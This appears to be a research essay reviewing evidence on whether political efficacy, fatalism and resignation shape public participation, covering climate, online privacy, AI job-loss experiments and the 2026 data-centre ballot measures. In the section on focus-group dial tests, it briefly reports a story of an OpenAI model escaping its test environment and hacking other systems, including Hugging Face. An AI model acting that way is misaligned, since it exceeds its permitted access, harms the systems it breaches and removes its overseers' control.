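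Among adolescents, political participation seems to shape attitudes more than attitudes shape participation. Quintelier and van Deth (2014), in *Supporting Democracy*, interviewed more than 3,000 young Belgians at 16, 18 and 21. Participation strengthened their interest in politics, efficacy, confidence and norms of citizenship clearly more than those attitudes strengthened participation. Šerek and colleagues surveyed 768 Czech pupils twice, a year and a half apart, and found that participation predicted later attitudes, but attitudes did not predict later participation. Pupils who had protested or signed petitions later felt more capable and thought local officials less responsive, whereas those who had volunteered thought officials more responsive. Working for parties or contacting politicians changed neither belief.

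The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers an explanation. Bem argued in 1972 that people with weak or unclear attitudes work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Most 16-year-olds have had little time to form a view of their own political abilities, so they may learn a good deal about them from a first demonstration. Most adults have settled views about politics in general, but many may have none about AI, and could resemble the teenagers in that respect. This is speculation, because none of these studies dealt with AI.

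In *Exploring the Relationship Between Non-institutionalized Political Participation and Political Efficacy*, Alscher and Costa (2025) surveyed 444 pupils in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, at about age 13 and again a year later. They asked about petitions, demonstrations and boycotts, which are open to people too young to vote. Pupils with higher internal efficacy took part more a year later, with an effect of 0.29, and participation had no effect on either kind of efficacy. This is the opposite of the Czech result, but the finding is fragile. Before they adjusted for gender, immigration background and type of school, the effect was 0.17 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and more than a third of the pupils gave no usable answers on external efficacy in the second year.

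Alscher and Costa also review panel studies of adults, which have more consistent results. In a German election study, internal efficacy predicted conventional participation three and even seven years later, and in an American one it did so after a few months, while external efficacy did not. Believing in one's own competence therefore probably leads adults to participate a little more. The evidence that believing government is responsive has the same effect comes mainly from Finkel's 1985 study, and most later panel studies have not found it.

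### Do the distrustful protest?

In 1968 the sociologist William Gamson suggested that people are readiest to mobilise when they have a strong sense of efficacy and little trust in government, because they believe that influence is both possible and necessary. By this reasoning, citizens would be unlikely to march over AI if they trusted the government to regulate it well or felt unable to influence it. Bandura similarly expected capable people in an unresponsive system to try to change it together.

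Most early tests found that people with high internal and low external efficacy were more likely to protest but no more likely to use conventional channels. Pollock (1983), in *The Participatory Consequences Of Internal And External Political Efficacy*, thought that these tests had looked at too few activities. He found that such people leaned towards protest but also did the kinds of conventional politics that take initiative. Around the same time, other American researchers reported very high participation among Black Americans who distrusted the government and felt personally effective. They attributed it partly to shared norms that called for political action to improve the group's position, so individual attitudes may not have been enough by themselves.

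The panels give Gamson's hypothesis less support. In Seattle, people with low external efficacy followed the news slightly more but did not become more politically active. People with little faith in their fellow citizens voted slightly more. In the German panel, pupils with low external efficacy did take part more the following year, as Gamson would expect, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. None of these panels tested the combination that his hypothesis is about. The German pupils would have been a poor group to test it on, because most of those who felt capable also thought politicians were responsive.

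The Czech results raise a more serious doubt about Gamson's explanation. Protesting made young people there feel more capable and see officials as less responsive, which is the combination of beliefs that Gamson thought led to protest. Researchers who surveyed protesters only afterwards would find many confident, distrustful people and could easily mistake an effect of protest for its cause. Pollock's finding is open to the same objection. Gamson may still be right about why people who have protested once do so again, since each protest would strengthen the beliefs that make the next one more likely.

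### Efficacy, anger and identity

Political efficacy is a belief about individuals and governments, but people protest in groups. In 2008 the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears published a meta-analysis comparing three explanations for collective action. People might act because they think their group can succeed (collective efficacy), feel that it has suffered an injustice, or identify with it. Across 182 effects, all three had a medium-sized influence, and each still had an influence when the researchers held the others constant.

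They also found that anger about an injustice predicted action better than an unemotional judgement that something was unfair. Efficacy and a sense of injustice both predicted action better when the grievance was incidental, such as a particular unwelcome decision, than when it was structural, such as lasting discrimination. Identifying with a group predicted action in both cases. A planned data centre is a fairly good example of an incidental grievance. The general power of AI companies looks more structural, and people who are uneasy about it seldom have a group to identify with, although a union whose members face automation is an exception.

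Anger and efficacy are connected, although the meta-analysis found that anger also had an influence of its own, which gives some support to the idea that it can make up for a lack of efficacy. *Efficacy, emotions and the habit of participation*, which draws on American election surveys of the same people between 1990 and 1992, reports that internal efficacy increased participation partly by making people angry rather than afraid about policies that threatened them, though mainly among younger citizens. If this holds for AI, people who doubt themselves may respond to bad news about AI with fear, which does not have the same effect, and polls that measure only worry would miss the difference. Much of the research on collective action also measures people's willingness to act, and people who say they are willing do not always follow through.

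### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence narrowly favours Campbell's group and Bandura over the sceptics, and only for internal efficacy. In the Seattle panel, raising someone's internal efficacy by one standard deviation would have added roughly a twentieth of a point to their score on a five-point scale of political activity, about as much as average activity rose between the two interviews, which spanned a presidential campaign. An effect of that size could build up over many years or swing a close vote, but it can't explain why most people do so little in politics. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view, that most people would rather not be involved, fits that fact better.

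The sceptics have the better case on external efficacy. People who think officials ignore them are not much less active than others who are equally confident in themselves, and they may be slightly more attentive. Draper and Turow would add that these people could be right about officials. The fall in external efficacy among Seattle's activists and Czech protesters is consistent with this, since both groups had tried to influence politics and presumably learned from the experience. But Finkel's voters and campaigners came away from theirs with more external efficacy.

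Low external efficacy on AI is therefore weak evidence that people will withdraw from decisions about it. Fatalists may be more likely to withdraw, but the standard questions about political efficacy do not distinguish them from people who merely think that officials ignore them. Collective efficacy, the belief that people can bring about change by acting together, comes closer to capturing fatalism. Van Zomeren's results suggest that losing it would reduce participation more than losing faith in officials would.

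## Whether fatalism about climate change and online privacy leads to inaction

Climate researchers have asked people whether they think it is too late to act, and privacy researchers have asked whether they have resigned themselves to losing control of their data. Psychologists have also tried in experiments to make people more hopeful about climate change, then measured whether they did more to address it. Both subjects resemble AI in that most people find them technical, large companies have a strong interest in the outcome, and one person's efforts make almost no difference.

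### How common climate fatalism is

Some writers call climate fatalism "doomism". *I have no future*, an academic comment article, argues that doomism is dangerous because it produces despair, which undermines action. But surveys find few doomists. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, only 9% of Americans thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* surveyed 1,431 Canadians in August and September 2025 and found that 11–12% believed climate action no longer matters. The share was as high as 37% among users of the social network Bluesky.

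The same Canadians guessed that 42% of the country were doomers. This mistake could do harm of its own, because people who think others have given up may doubt that a campaign would attract enough supporters, and so have low collective efficacy without being fatalists themselves.

Many more people expect governments to fail. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a March 2026 Pew poll of 3,524 US adults, in which 62% said that countries would not avoid the worst impacts, nine points more than before. People can make that forecast and still believe that governments could succeed if they tried. In the same poll, 87% of Democrats and Democratic leaners supported more US climate policy, so many of them must have expected failure and still wanted action. Americans who have little confidence in their government to regulate AI may be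 making a similar forecast.

### Whether fatalists do less

In *Unstoppable climate change?*, Mayer and Smith (2019) used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to act, but the strength of this link depended on whether they were fatalists.

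These surveys cannot show that the belief came before the inaction. Adam Aron, who runs a climate psychology laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the order is often reversed. In Nautilus' *You're More of a Climate Skeptic Than You Think*, he says excuses for delay are often self-serving: "Oh, it's too late, so I don't need to do anything." If he is right, someone who does not want to give up flying may adopt fatalism as a justification, and persuading them that it is not too late might only lead them to find another excuse.

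*System Change, not Climate Change* (Uysal, Vestergren and colleagues, 2024), a study of efficacy and environmental activism, covers fewer countries than Mayer and Smith's study but measures action more precisely. It uses surveys of 18,746 people in 12 countries, including Germany, Japan, Russia and the Philippines. Respondents said whether, in the previous five years, they had signed an environmental petition, given money to an environmental group or joined a protest, and whether they belonged to such a group. The researchers counted these activities to give each person a score from 0 to 4, and the average was only 0.52.

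The study measured efficacy on a five-point scale, using three statements that people could reject: that it is too difficult for someone like them to do much about the environment, that there is no point in doing what they can unless others do the same, and that they find it hard to know whether the way they live is helpful or harmful. People who scored one point higher had done 0.17 more of the four activities, after allowing for how concerned they were about the environment.

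The link was stronger in countries that scored higher on an index of environmental policy, which covers climate efforts. A one-point difference in efficacy went with 0.25 more activities in high-scoring countries, 0.17 more in middle-scoring countries and 0.10 more in low-scoring countries. Uysal and colleagues suggest that people act on their confidence more readily when they see their government working on the problem too. Oser and colleagues' meta-analysis found some signs of the opposite pattern for politics in general, with efficacy mattering less for offline participation in the healthiest democracies.

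The study's explanation is uncertain for three reasons. It measured past activity, so successful activism could have produced the confidence. It covered only 12 countries, so a few could drive the result, and Russia, Thailand and the Philippines had both low scores for environmental policy and the most repressive governments. People in countries with weak policies also reported fewer activities, which leaves less variation for confidence to explain. Still, the pattern gives little reason to expect that bad government will provoke confident citizens into action. If the pattern holds for AI, a campaign to raise people's confidence would have the least effect in the countries that regulate AI worst.

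Alarm about climate change does not necessarily lead to fatalism. *Evidence for motivated control* describes two surveys, one of them international, in which people with stronger negative emotions about climate change had higher efficacy and did more about it. The paper's explanation is that people who feel threatened restore a sense of control by convincing themselves that they can do something. In a 2015 experiment by Hornsey and others that supports this explanation, participants who received a more threatening message had higher collective efficacy afterward than those who received a milder one, though their faith in their own individual actions did not change.

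The kind of bad feeling may matter. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release on research led by Anglia Ruskin University, reports that people who currently felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while people who felt dread were less likely to. This is another correlation, but dread seems closer to fatalism than fear does, because it usually involves expecting something inescapable.

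### Experiments that try to raise hope or efficacy

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) is a meta-analysis of 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change, from supporting policies to eating less meat. In the surveys, more hopeful people were more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation was highest, at 0.40, for hope about actions that people could take themselves or with others. It was −0.40 for hope based on the belief that climate change is not a serious problem. These correlations don't show whether hope or engagement comes first, but experiments can, because researchers decide at random who receives a message.

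The 24 experiments had weaker results. Researchers usually report such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0, the message made no difference. If it is 0.5, the average person who received the message scored higher than 69% of those who did not, assuming scores follow a bell curve. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

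Across all the hope messages, the effect size d was 0.08. The most common kind told people that society could solve the problem, for example by describing recent policies, solar panels or climate marches. Twelve such messages had an average d of 0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average person who read one would have scored higher than 52% of the people who had not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

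Messages about personal efficacy had an effect of d = 0.18, meaning that the average recipient scored higher than 57% of the comparison group. But only two messages were of this kind, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. One example is telling people that a government agency is likely to take ordinary citizens' feedback into account. Political scientists would call this a message about external efficacy, so this small and uncertain effect is some of the only experimental evidence that believing officials are responsive leads people to act.

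A training programme and a computer simulation did much better, with an average d of 0.49. Both took far longer than reading a message, which is encouraging for deliberative forums, which also take time. But these seem to be the two experiments in the meta-analysis that had no control group and only compared participants before and after, so some of the gain could come from participants giving the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

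The hope messages made people more hopeful, with an average d of 0.31. But with one unusual study excluded, the messages that raised hope most were no better at raising engagement. Hopeful messages could conceivably help people persist for years without prompting them to do more right away. Few of these studies would have detected that, because 21 of the 24 experiments measured engagement immediately afterwards.

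Later experiments also found that people can come to believe an action works without becoming more willing to take it. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 US adults to one of 17 short exercises or to a control group. Thirteen exercises strengthened people's belief that actions such as driving less or volunteering would do good if many people took them, but only six made people intend to take more of these actions. Telling people how much each action would cut greenhouse gas emissions raised their estimate of its impact but did not reliably increase their intentions to act.

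All six successful exercises involved thinking about the future. In the most effective one, participants imagined themselves living through a bad future that action on climate change could have prevented, which left them angrier and more afraid. Imagining this future helped, perhaps because the exercise presented it as preventable. The researchers measured only intentions, though.

*Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021) reports a smaller British experiment in which 161 adults watched a short video about the threat of climate change. Some then watched another about what individuals or groups could do. They became more confident that the actions would work, but no more confident that they or others could easily take them, and no more committed to acting. The researchers suspect that the good news made the problem seem less urgent. Their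 sample was large enough to reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also reviewed earlier attempts to raise climate efficacy and found at least as many failures as successes.

The best result so far comes from an experiment on political action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents. One of the most effective was a message that combined an appeal to collective efficacy with a promise that taking part would make people happier and help them form friendships. Its example was the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, which it credited with helping to advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act. Participants then wrote about their own experiences of collective action.

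The message raised public advocacy, such as joining a group's mailing list or committing to attend a march, by 10 points on a 100-point index (d = 0.30). Political advocacy, which included signing petitions and writing to representatives, rose by 6 points (d = 0.16). Follow-up studies suggested that the stronger belief in collective action accounted for most of the effect, but neither the efficacy part nor the emotional part worked as well alone as the two did together.

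These effects are several times larger than the 0.05 effect of telling people that society can solve the problem. One plausible reason is that the older messages seldom suggested that readers could take part, while this one described ordinary people winning and then immediately offered participants something to do. A similar message about AI would need to describe a real victory, since a made-up one would mislead people in the way Draper and Turow warn against in their theory of resignation. The pauses on permits for large data centres in New York and Texas might be suitable examples.

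Goldwert and colleagues also asked participants to write to their representatives and delivered the letters, which is a much better test than asking about intentions. In the control group, 41% wrote one. An appeal to patriotism produced the most letters, raising the odds of writing by 27% and the share who wrote to about 47%. A different message had the largest effect on political advocacy overall. The researchers tried to contact everyone again two weeks later, but only 25% replied, too few to tell whether any of the effects lasted. Most of the approaches had little effect on Republicans.

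### Experiments that make people gloomier

Fatalism could also discourage people even if optimism does little to encourage them. Researchers who tested gloomy messages about climate change report in Scientific American that the messages did not change support for climate policies. The messages did reduce the effort participants put into a task that led to tree planting, but made them more willing to share a post about climate change. If sharing a post counts as public action, the messages reduced private action while encouraging public action. But a message can be gloomy without saying that the outcome is inevitable, so this is only an indirect test of fatalism.

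*Wired to fail?*, a conference abstract, describes a more direct test. A popular explanation for climate inaction is that evolution left people badly equipped to handle distant, abstract threats. The researchers suspect that hearing this explanation makes inaction seem natural and unavoidable. They planned a large experiment for spring 2026 in which participants would read the evolutionary explanation, an account of successful climate campaigns, or an unrelated text. They would then measure fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policies, and intentions to act. The abstract, for a session on 11 August, gives no results.

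The same design could test the effect of the AI industry's claims of inevitability, using a text about an unstoppable AI race. Even a clear effect in the climate experiment would be only suggestive evidence about AI, because most people have heard about climate change for decades, so a single text may influence their views on it less than their views on AI.

### Resignation over online privacy

The best-known figure for resignation about online privacy is 58%, from a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users that Turow and colleagues commissioned in February and March 2015. The researchers classed respondents as resigned if they agreed with two particular statements, which they heard among a series of six in random order. Overall, 84% agreed with "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and 65% agreed that they had "come to accept" that they had little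 control over this.

The number is less informative than it seems. If the two answers were unrelated, 55% of people would agree with both by chance. Nearly everyone agrees with the first statement, that they want control, so the measure depends heavily on what respondents think "come to accept" means. Someone who accepts that she has little control today, but thinks a new law could give her some, would agree with both statements without believing that the loss is inevitable.

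Resignation also did not predict whether people would give up their data. Turow and colleagues asked whether respondents would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts, and 43% said yes. Resigned people made up 57% of those who said yes, almost exactly their share of the whole sample, and they were neither more nor less likely than others to accept various versions of the offer. People who thought such exchanges were fair accepted them much more often. The figures support the researchers' conclusion that many people who hand over their data are resigned, but they provide no evidence that resignation is the reason.

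A 2017 German survey of 1,008 people also found that those who feel powerless do not necessarily give up. Christoph Lutz, Christian Pieter Hoffmann and Giulia Ranzini, whose work Grant (2021) summarises in *Data Capitalism and the User*, used the survey to study "privacy cynicism", a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation that makes protecting one's data seem futile. Powerlessness was the most common of these attitudes and resignation the least common. People who worried more about privacy did more to protect it, and people with better internet skills were less cynical, though still mistrustful.

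The German and American results conflict less than they seem to. Lutz and colleagues counted people as resigned if they thought that protecting themselves was pointless, whereas Turow and colleagues counted people who wanted control but had come to accept having little. Many of the Americans classed as resigned might have been classed as merely powerless in the German survey. Germany has also long had stricter data protection law, so people there may have better reason to think that their choices count. Together the two studies suggest that a sense of powerlessness over data is common and that giving up entirely is much rarer.

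### Giving up on settings but not on laws

A person can reasonably give up on changing privacy settings and still demand a privacy law, as many resigned Americans who wanted Congress to act in 2022 seem to have done. The demand for laws was already strong in 2015, when Turow and colleagues cited a survey by the consultancy Bain in which two-thirds of more than 900 consumers wanted it to be illegal for companies to collect or use their data without consent.

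Ignorance of the law may weaken that demand more than resignation does. In the 2015 survey, 49% of internet users wrongly believed a supermarket needed their permission to sell information about their food purchases, and 69% did not know a pharmacy could sell information about the over-the-counter drugs they bought. People who think the law already protects them have no reason to ask for a new one. The same could happen with AI if people assume rules on automated hiring or benefits decisions already exist.

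Confidence in private action can even weaken commitment to political action. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, researchers taught people which personal changes would cut emissions most. Participants committed to more of those changes but became less committed to collective action such as voting and protesting. The researchers had not given participants figures on the impact of collective action, and think that doing so might have prevented the decline.

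Sinclair and colleagues point out that the oil company British Petroleum developed the method of calculating individuals' carbon footprints, and that too much attention to these footprints could make systemic change seem less urgent. Privacy settings might have a similar effect, since they encourage people to manage privacy themselves rather than treat it as a legal question. People who have given up on their settings could then be the most open to a campaign for legislation, though this would depend on whether they thought the campaign could succeed. None of these studies tested this possibility.

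Even people who believe in collective action often don't take part in it. *Hope and Fear*, a survey of students in northern California, found that 86% agreed that collective action would help combat climate change or environmental damage, and 80% thought their own actions had an influence. Yet only 25% had joined a climate protest even sometimes, while 72% regularly or occasionally chose not to buy certain products. Few of these students were fatalists, so something else kept most of them from protesting. Joining a protest takes more time than refusing to buy a product, and usually requires someone to go with.

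The most useful comparison for democratic oversight would be between the political action of resigned people and that of equally worried people who are not resigned. Turow and colleagues' 2015 report does not make this comparison. Its questions cover what people think of data collection, how much control they feel they have, what they know about the law and whether they would accept a supermarket's discounts, but not whether they had ever written to a legislator about data collection.

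## Whether powerlessness weakens public pressure on AI policy

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments about AI itself. Most gave people a short text about AI's effects on jobs and then asked what they wanted from politics. The results conflict. Evidence also comes from the midterm elections of November 2026, when communities in ten American states voted on data centres.

### Reading that AI will take jobs

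*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports the experiments that best support the worry that powerlessness weakens public pressure. It begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers accounted for political views, social background and attitudes to technology. *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) dates the survey to April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* (ScienceBlog) puts the average response at 3.16 on a five-point scale, which is only slightly pessimistic.

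The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Each participant read a scenario in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. Those who read that AI eliminated more jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog describes the effect as very large and says it did not depend on people's politics. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result from 400 Americans.

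Powerlessness is one possible explanation. Someone who has just read that AI will destroy jobs may conclude that this will happen whatever the public thinks, and see no point in joining the debate. But the researchers did not study the psychological mechanism, as the University of Vienna acknowledged when it announced the results. Participants may instead have blamed politicians for failing to protect workers, or disliked the AI they read about and wanted to avoid it, including discussions about its future. A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by asking participants, after they read the text, whether they think citizens can influence AI.

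Granulo and colleagues recommend telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's effect on work. That may be good advice, but their experiments did not test it, because the more cheerful scenario was about jobs, not the public's influence over AI. In the climate experiments, messages saying that society could solve the problem barely raised engagement.

### Signing a petition about AI

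Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave people a specific political act to perform. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing about AI's effects, and everyone else read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some of both.

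Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches, so a person could ask for more AI, for protection from it, or for a mixture of the two.

In the control group, which had heard no appeal from a politician, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition (17% chose the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one). So there was already considerable demand for political action.

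Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign, but only 320 people did, or about 3%. Roughly one in 15 of those who said they would sign did so. The difficulty of signing, rather than resignation, may explain this gap. The survey company did not let the researchers put the link beside the question, so participants reached it only on the last screen and then had to sign publicly on another website. Far more people wrote to their representatives in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment, where the researchers delivered the letters.

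The pessimistic speech raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced speech raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on willingness to sign, but the optimistic speech lowered it by 3.0 points and the balanced speech by 3.5.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's readiness to mobilise, but their figures support this only for the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech did not reduce it, and among people over 65 it raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, though the researchers looked at many subgroups and this result could be due to chance. The reductions came mainly from the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each cut willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy the falls were smaller and statistically indistinguishable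 from zero.

None of this seems to have lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again around the turn of the year, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

### Why the two studies disagree

Granulo and colleagues found that pessimism about jobs makes people less willing to engage politically with AI. But Battiston and colleagues found that pessimism doesn't affect whether people sign petitions, and that optimism makes them less likely to sign.

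The two studies used different control groups. Granulo and colleagues compared a good scenario with a bad one and had no neutral group, so they cannot tell whether the bad scenario discouraged people or the good one encouraged them. Their result is therefore compatible with pessimism having no effect. But the studies still conflict when the optimistic and pessimistic texts are compared directly. In the petition study, people who read the pessimistic speech were nearly 4 points more willing to sign than people who read the optimistic one, and the gap was more than 7 points in the American sample. Granulo and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction.

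The outcomes each team measured probably matter more. When Granulo and colleagues' universities described the survey results, they gave discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy as examples of political engagement. A warehouse worker who thinks AI will take her job may not want to help design policy but may still gladly sign a petition to protect workers from AI. If so, pessimism discourages people from helping to shape AI but leaves them willing to oppose it. Neither team tested this.

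The texts also treated politics differently. All three of Battiston and colleagues' speeches included the sentence "Our response to this challenge will define the character of our nation", and each ended with a promise of policies. Readers of the pessimistic speech therefore learned that jobs were at risk and that at least one politician intended to act. Granulo and colleagues' participants read scenarios about what AI would do to jobs. If the bad scenario made people feel powerless, a promise of action might have prevented that. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same forecast and including the promise for only one of them.

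But a politician's promise to handle AI sensibly may also make people feel that the matter is being dealt with, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect. That would explain why the balanced speech reduced signing.

The studies' dates explain less of the conflict. The European survey is old, but its age doesn't explain a conflict between the experiments. The petition study, however, finished the day before the 2024 US presidential election, and Americans may have been unusually tired of politicians' speeches after months of campaigning. That could be why the demobilising effect was largest there.

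Battiston and colleagues' study deserves more weight on public pressure on AI policy, because they used a neutral control group and asked about a specific act. It gives little support to the idea that bad news about AI makes people withdraw. The petition study does not contradict Granulo and colleagues' separate finding on trust in democracy, and over several years lower trust might affect participation in ways that would not show up after people read a single text once.

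### Timelines, first-hand use and real incidents

The speed of AI progress might make people fatalistic. A voter who believes that machines will replace most workers within two years could reasonably think that no law will pass in time. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of such forecasts in March 2024, in a study summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told each of 2,440 US adults that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave no timeline.

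UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that three forecasts of AI disruption, taken together, made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs to technology but did not change the policies they wanted. Shorter timelines did not generally increase worry or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because it seemed more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

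This is disappointing for campaigners who hope that urgency will produce demand for laws. It is also mild evidence against the fatalist account, since people who read that the change was two years away did not give up on policy either. But the experiment measured opinions about policy, and people can support a law while doubting that anyone will pass it.

Using AI seems to change opinions more than reading about it does. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain in July 2023 and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT for three work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. Afterwards, the users had a better opinion of AI and were less likely to support government limits on it. They also moved towards more progressive social policies, and Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected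 to benefit from AI themselves but worried about other people. Demand for limits on AI could therefore fall as more people use it, whether or not they feel powerless, although American polls in 2026 show no such fall.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested themes on 1,063 respondents and found that AI's risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers favour mobilising the public, so they had a stake in finding a message that works. Their result on jobs is also in tension with Granulo and colleagues' finding. They ranked themes against one another, so even the most effective theme may move few people.

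In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The firm then replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed real, and many participants were horrified.

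Participants supported six proposals, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Some of the liberals still doubted that the rules would work because they expected companies to flout them or government to enforce them badly. One woman, who supported the proposals despite her low confidence in enforcement, asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" The groups were too small to show how common her attitude is, but resigned Americans who want Congress to pass privacy laws seem to think similarly.

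### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them, according to a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They also rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

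Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Sherrod Brown, the state's new Democratic senator, had made data centres central to his campaign and called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also run on hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

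Leading the Future, a pro-AI political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that committees favouring AI had struggled to turn their money into victories.

Six months earlier, most Americans in Verasight's survey had felt they had little or no say over AI. Yet when communities could vote on AI data centers, they nearly always voted against them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek webinar that the voters he heard felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", Mills reports. He said they were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. If he is right, feeling powerless accompanied political action and may even have motivated it.

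These votes count against the strongest version of the efficacy tradition's claim, that people who feel powerless over AI become passive about everything connected with it. They are compatible with the weaker version, because most of these voters had come to choose governors and members of Congress, and marking one more box took almost no effort. A binding local vote also removes one of Bandura's reasons for giving up, because the side with more votes gets its way. However, some of the measures were only advisory, and voters took the same side on those.

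People also had to put the measures on the ballot and campaign for them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes Black environmental organisers who had fought for years over pollution and utility costs. People who campaign for that long are unlikely to be fatalists. The 41 places were not a random sample either, since campaigners had reason to concentrate on places where they expected to win.

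These votes may also have been only partly about AI. Opponents objected to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, and concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, took those objections seriously but thought that broader anxieties about AI had also influenced people's views. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some participants wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Still, banning a data centre in one Ohio town does not regulate the software that screens job applicants there.

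### Who decides when few people vote on an issue

Salience is political scientists' term for how important the public thinks an issue is compared with others. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it matters for AI policy because elected officials respond to demands from voters who care about an issue. When few voters care, elites and institutions largely determine policy, even if polls show a clear majority on one side. By this argument, a sense of powerlessness makes no difference if nobody's vote depends on AI, because officials can ignore the public whether or not it feels powerless.

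Until recently, the public gave AI low priority as an issue. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 newsletter article from Free Systems, noted that AI was not yet among Americans' 20 most important issues, though as of January no issue was rising faster.

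Polls from the midterms seem to contradict one another, but they measured different things. In Cygnal's poll, 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, and Buchanan called it "literally the bottom option". Yet data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and Reason headlined its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A voter may count data centres as one of several major factors and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices, and CBS found that data centres were not the most important issue. Cygnal also asked about AI, whereas the exit polls asked about data centres, and many voters may think of these as separate subjects.

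Together, the two polls show that opposing data centres is popular but that few people would change their vote over AI regulation alone. That popularity was still enough to affect some campaigns. Mamo noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican who lost and a Democrat who won, had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen their private polls. Buchanan's respondents named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries the Democrats should now crack down on.

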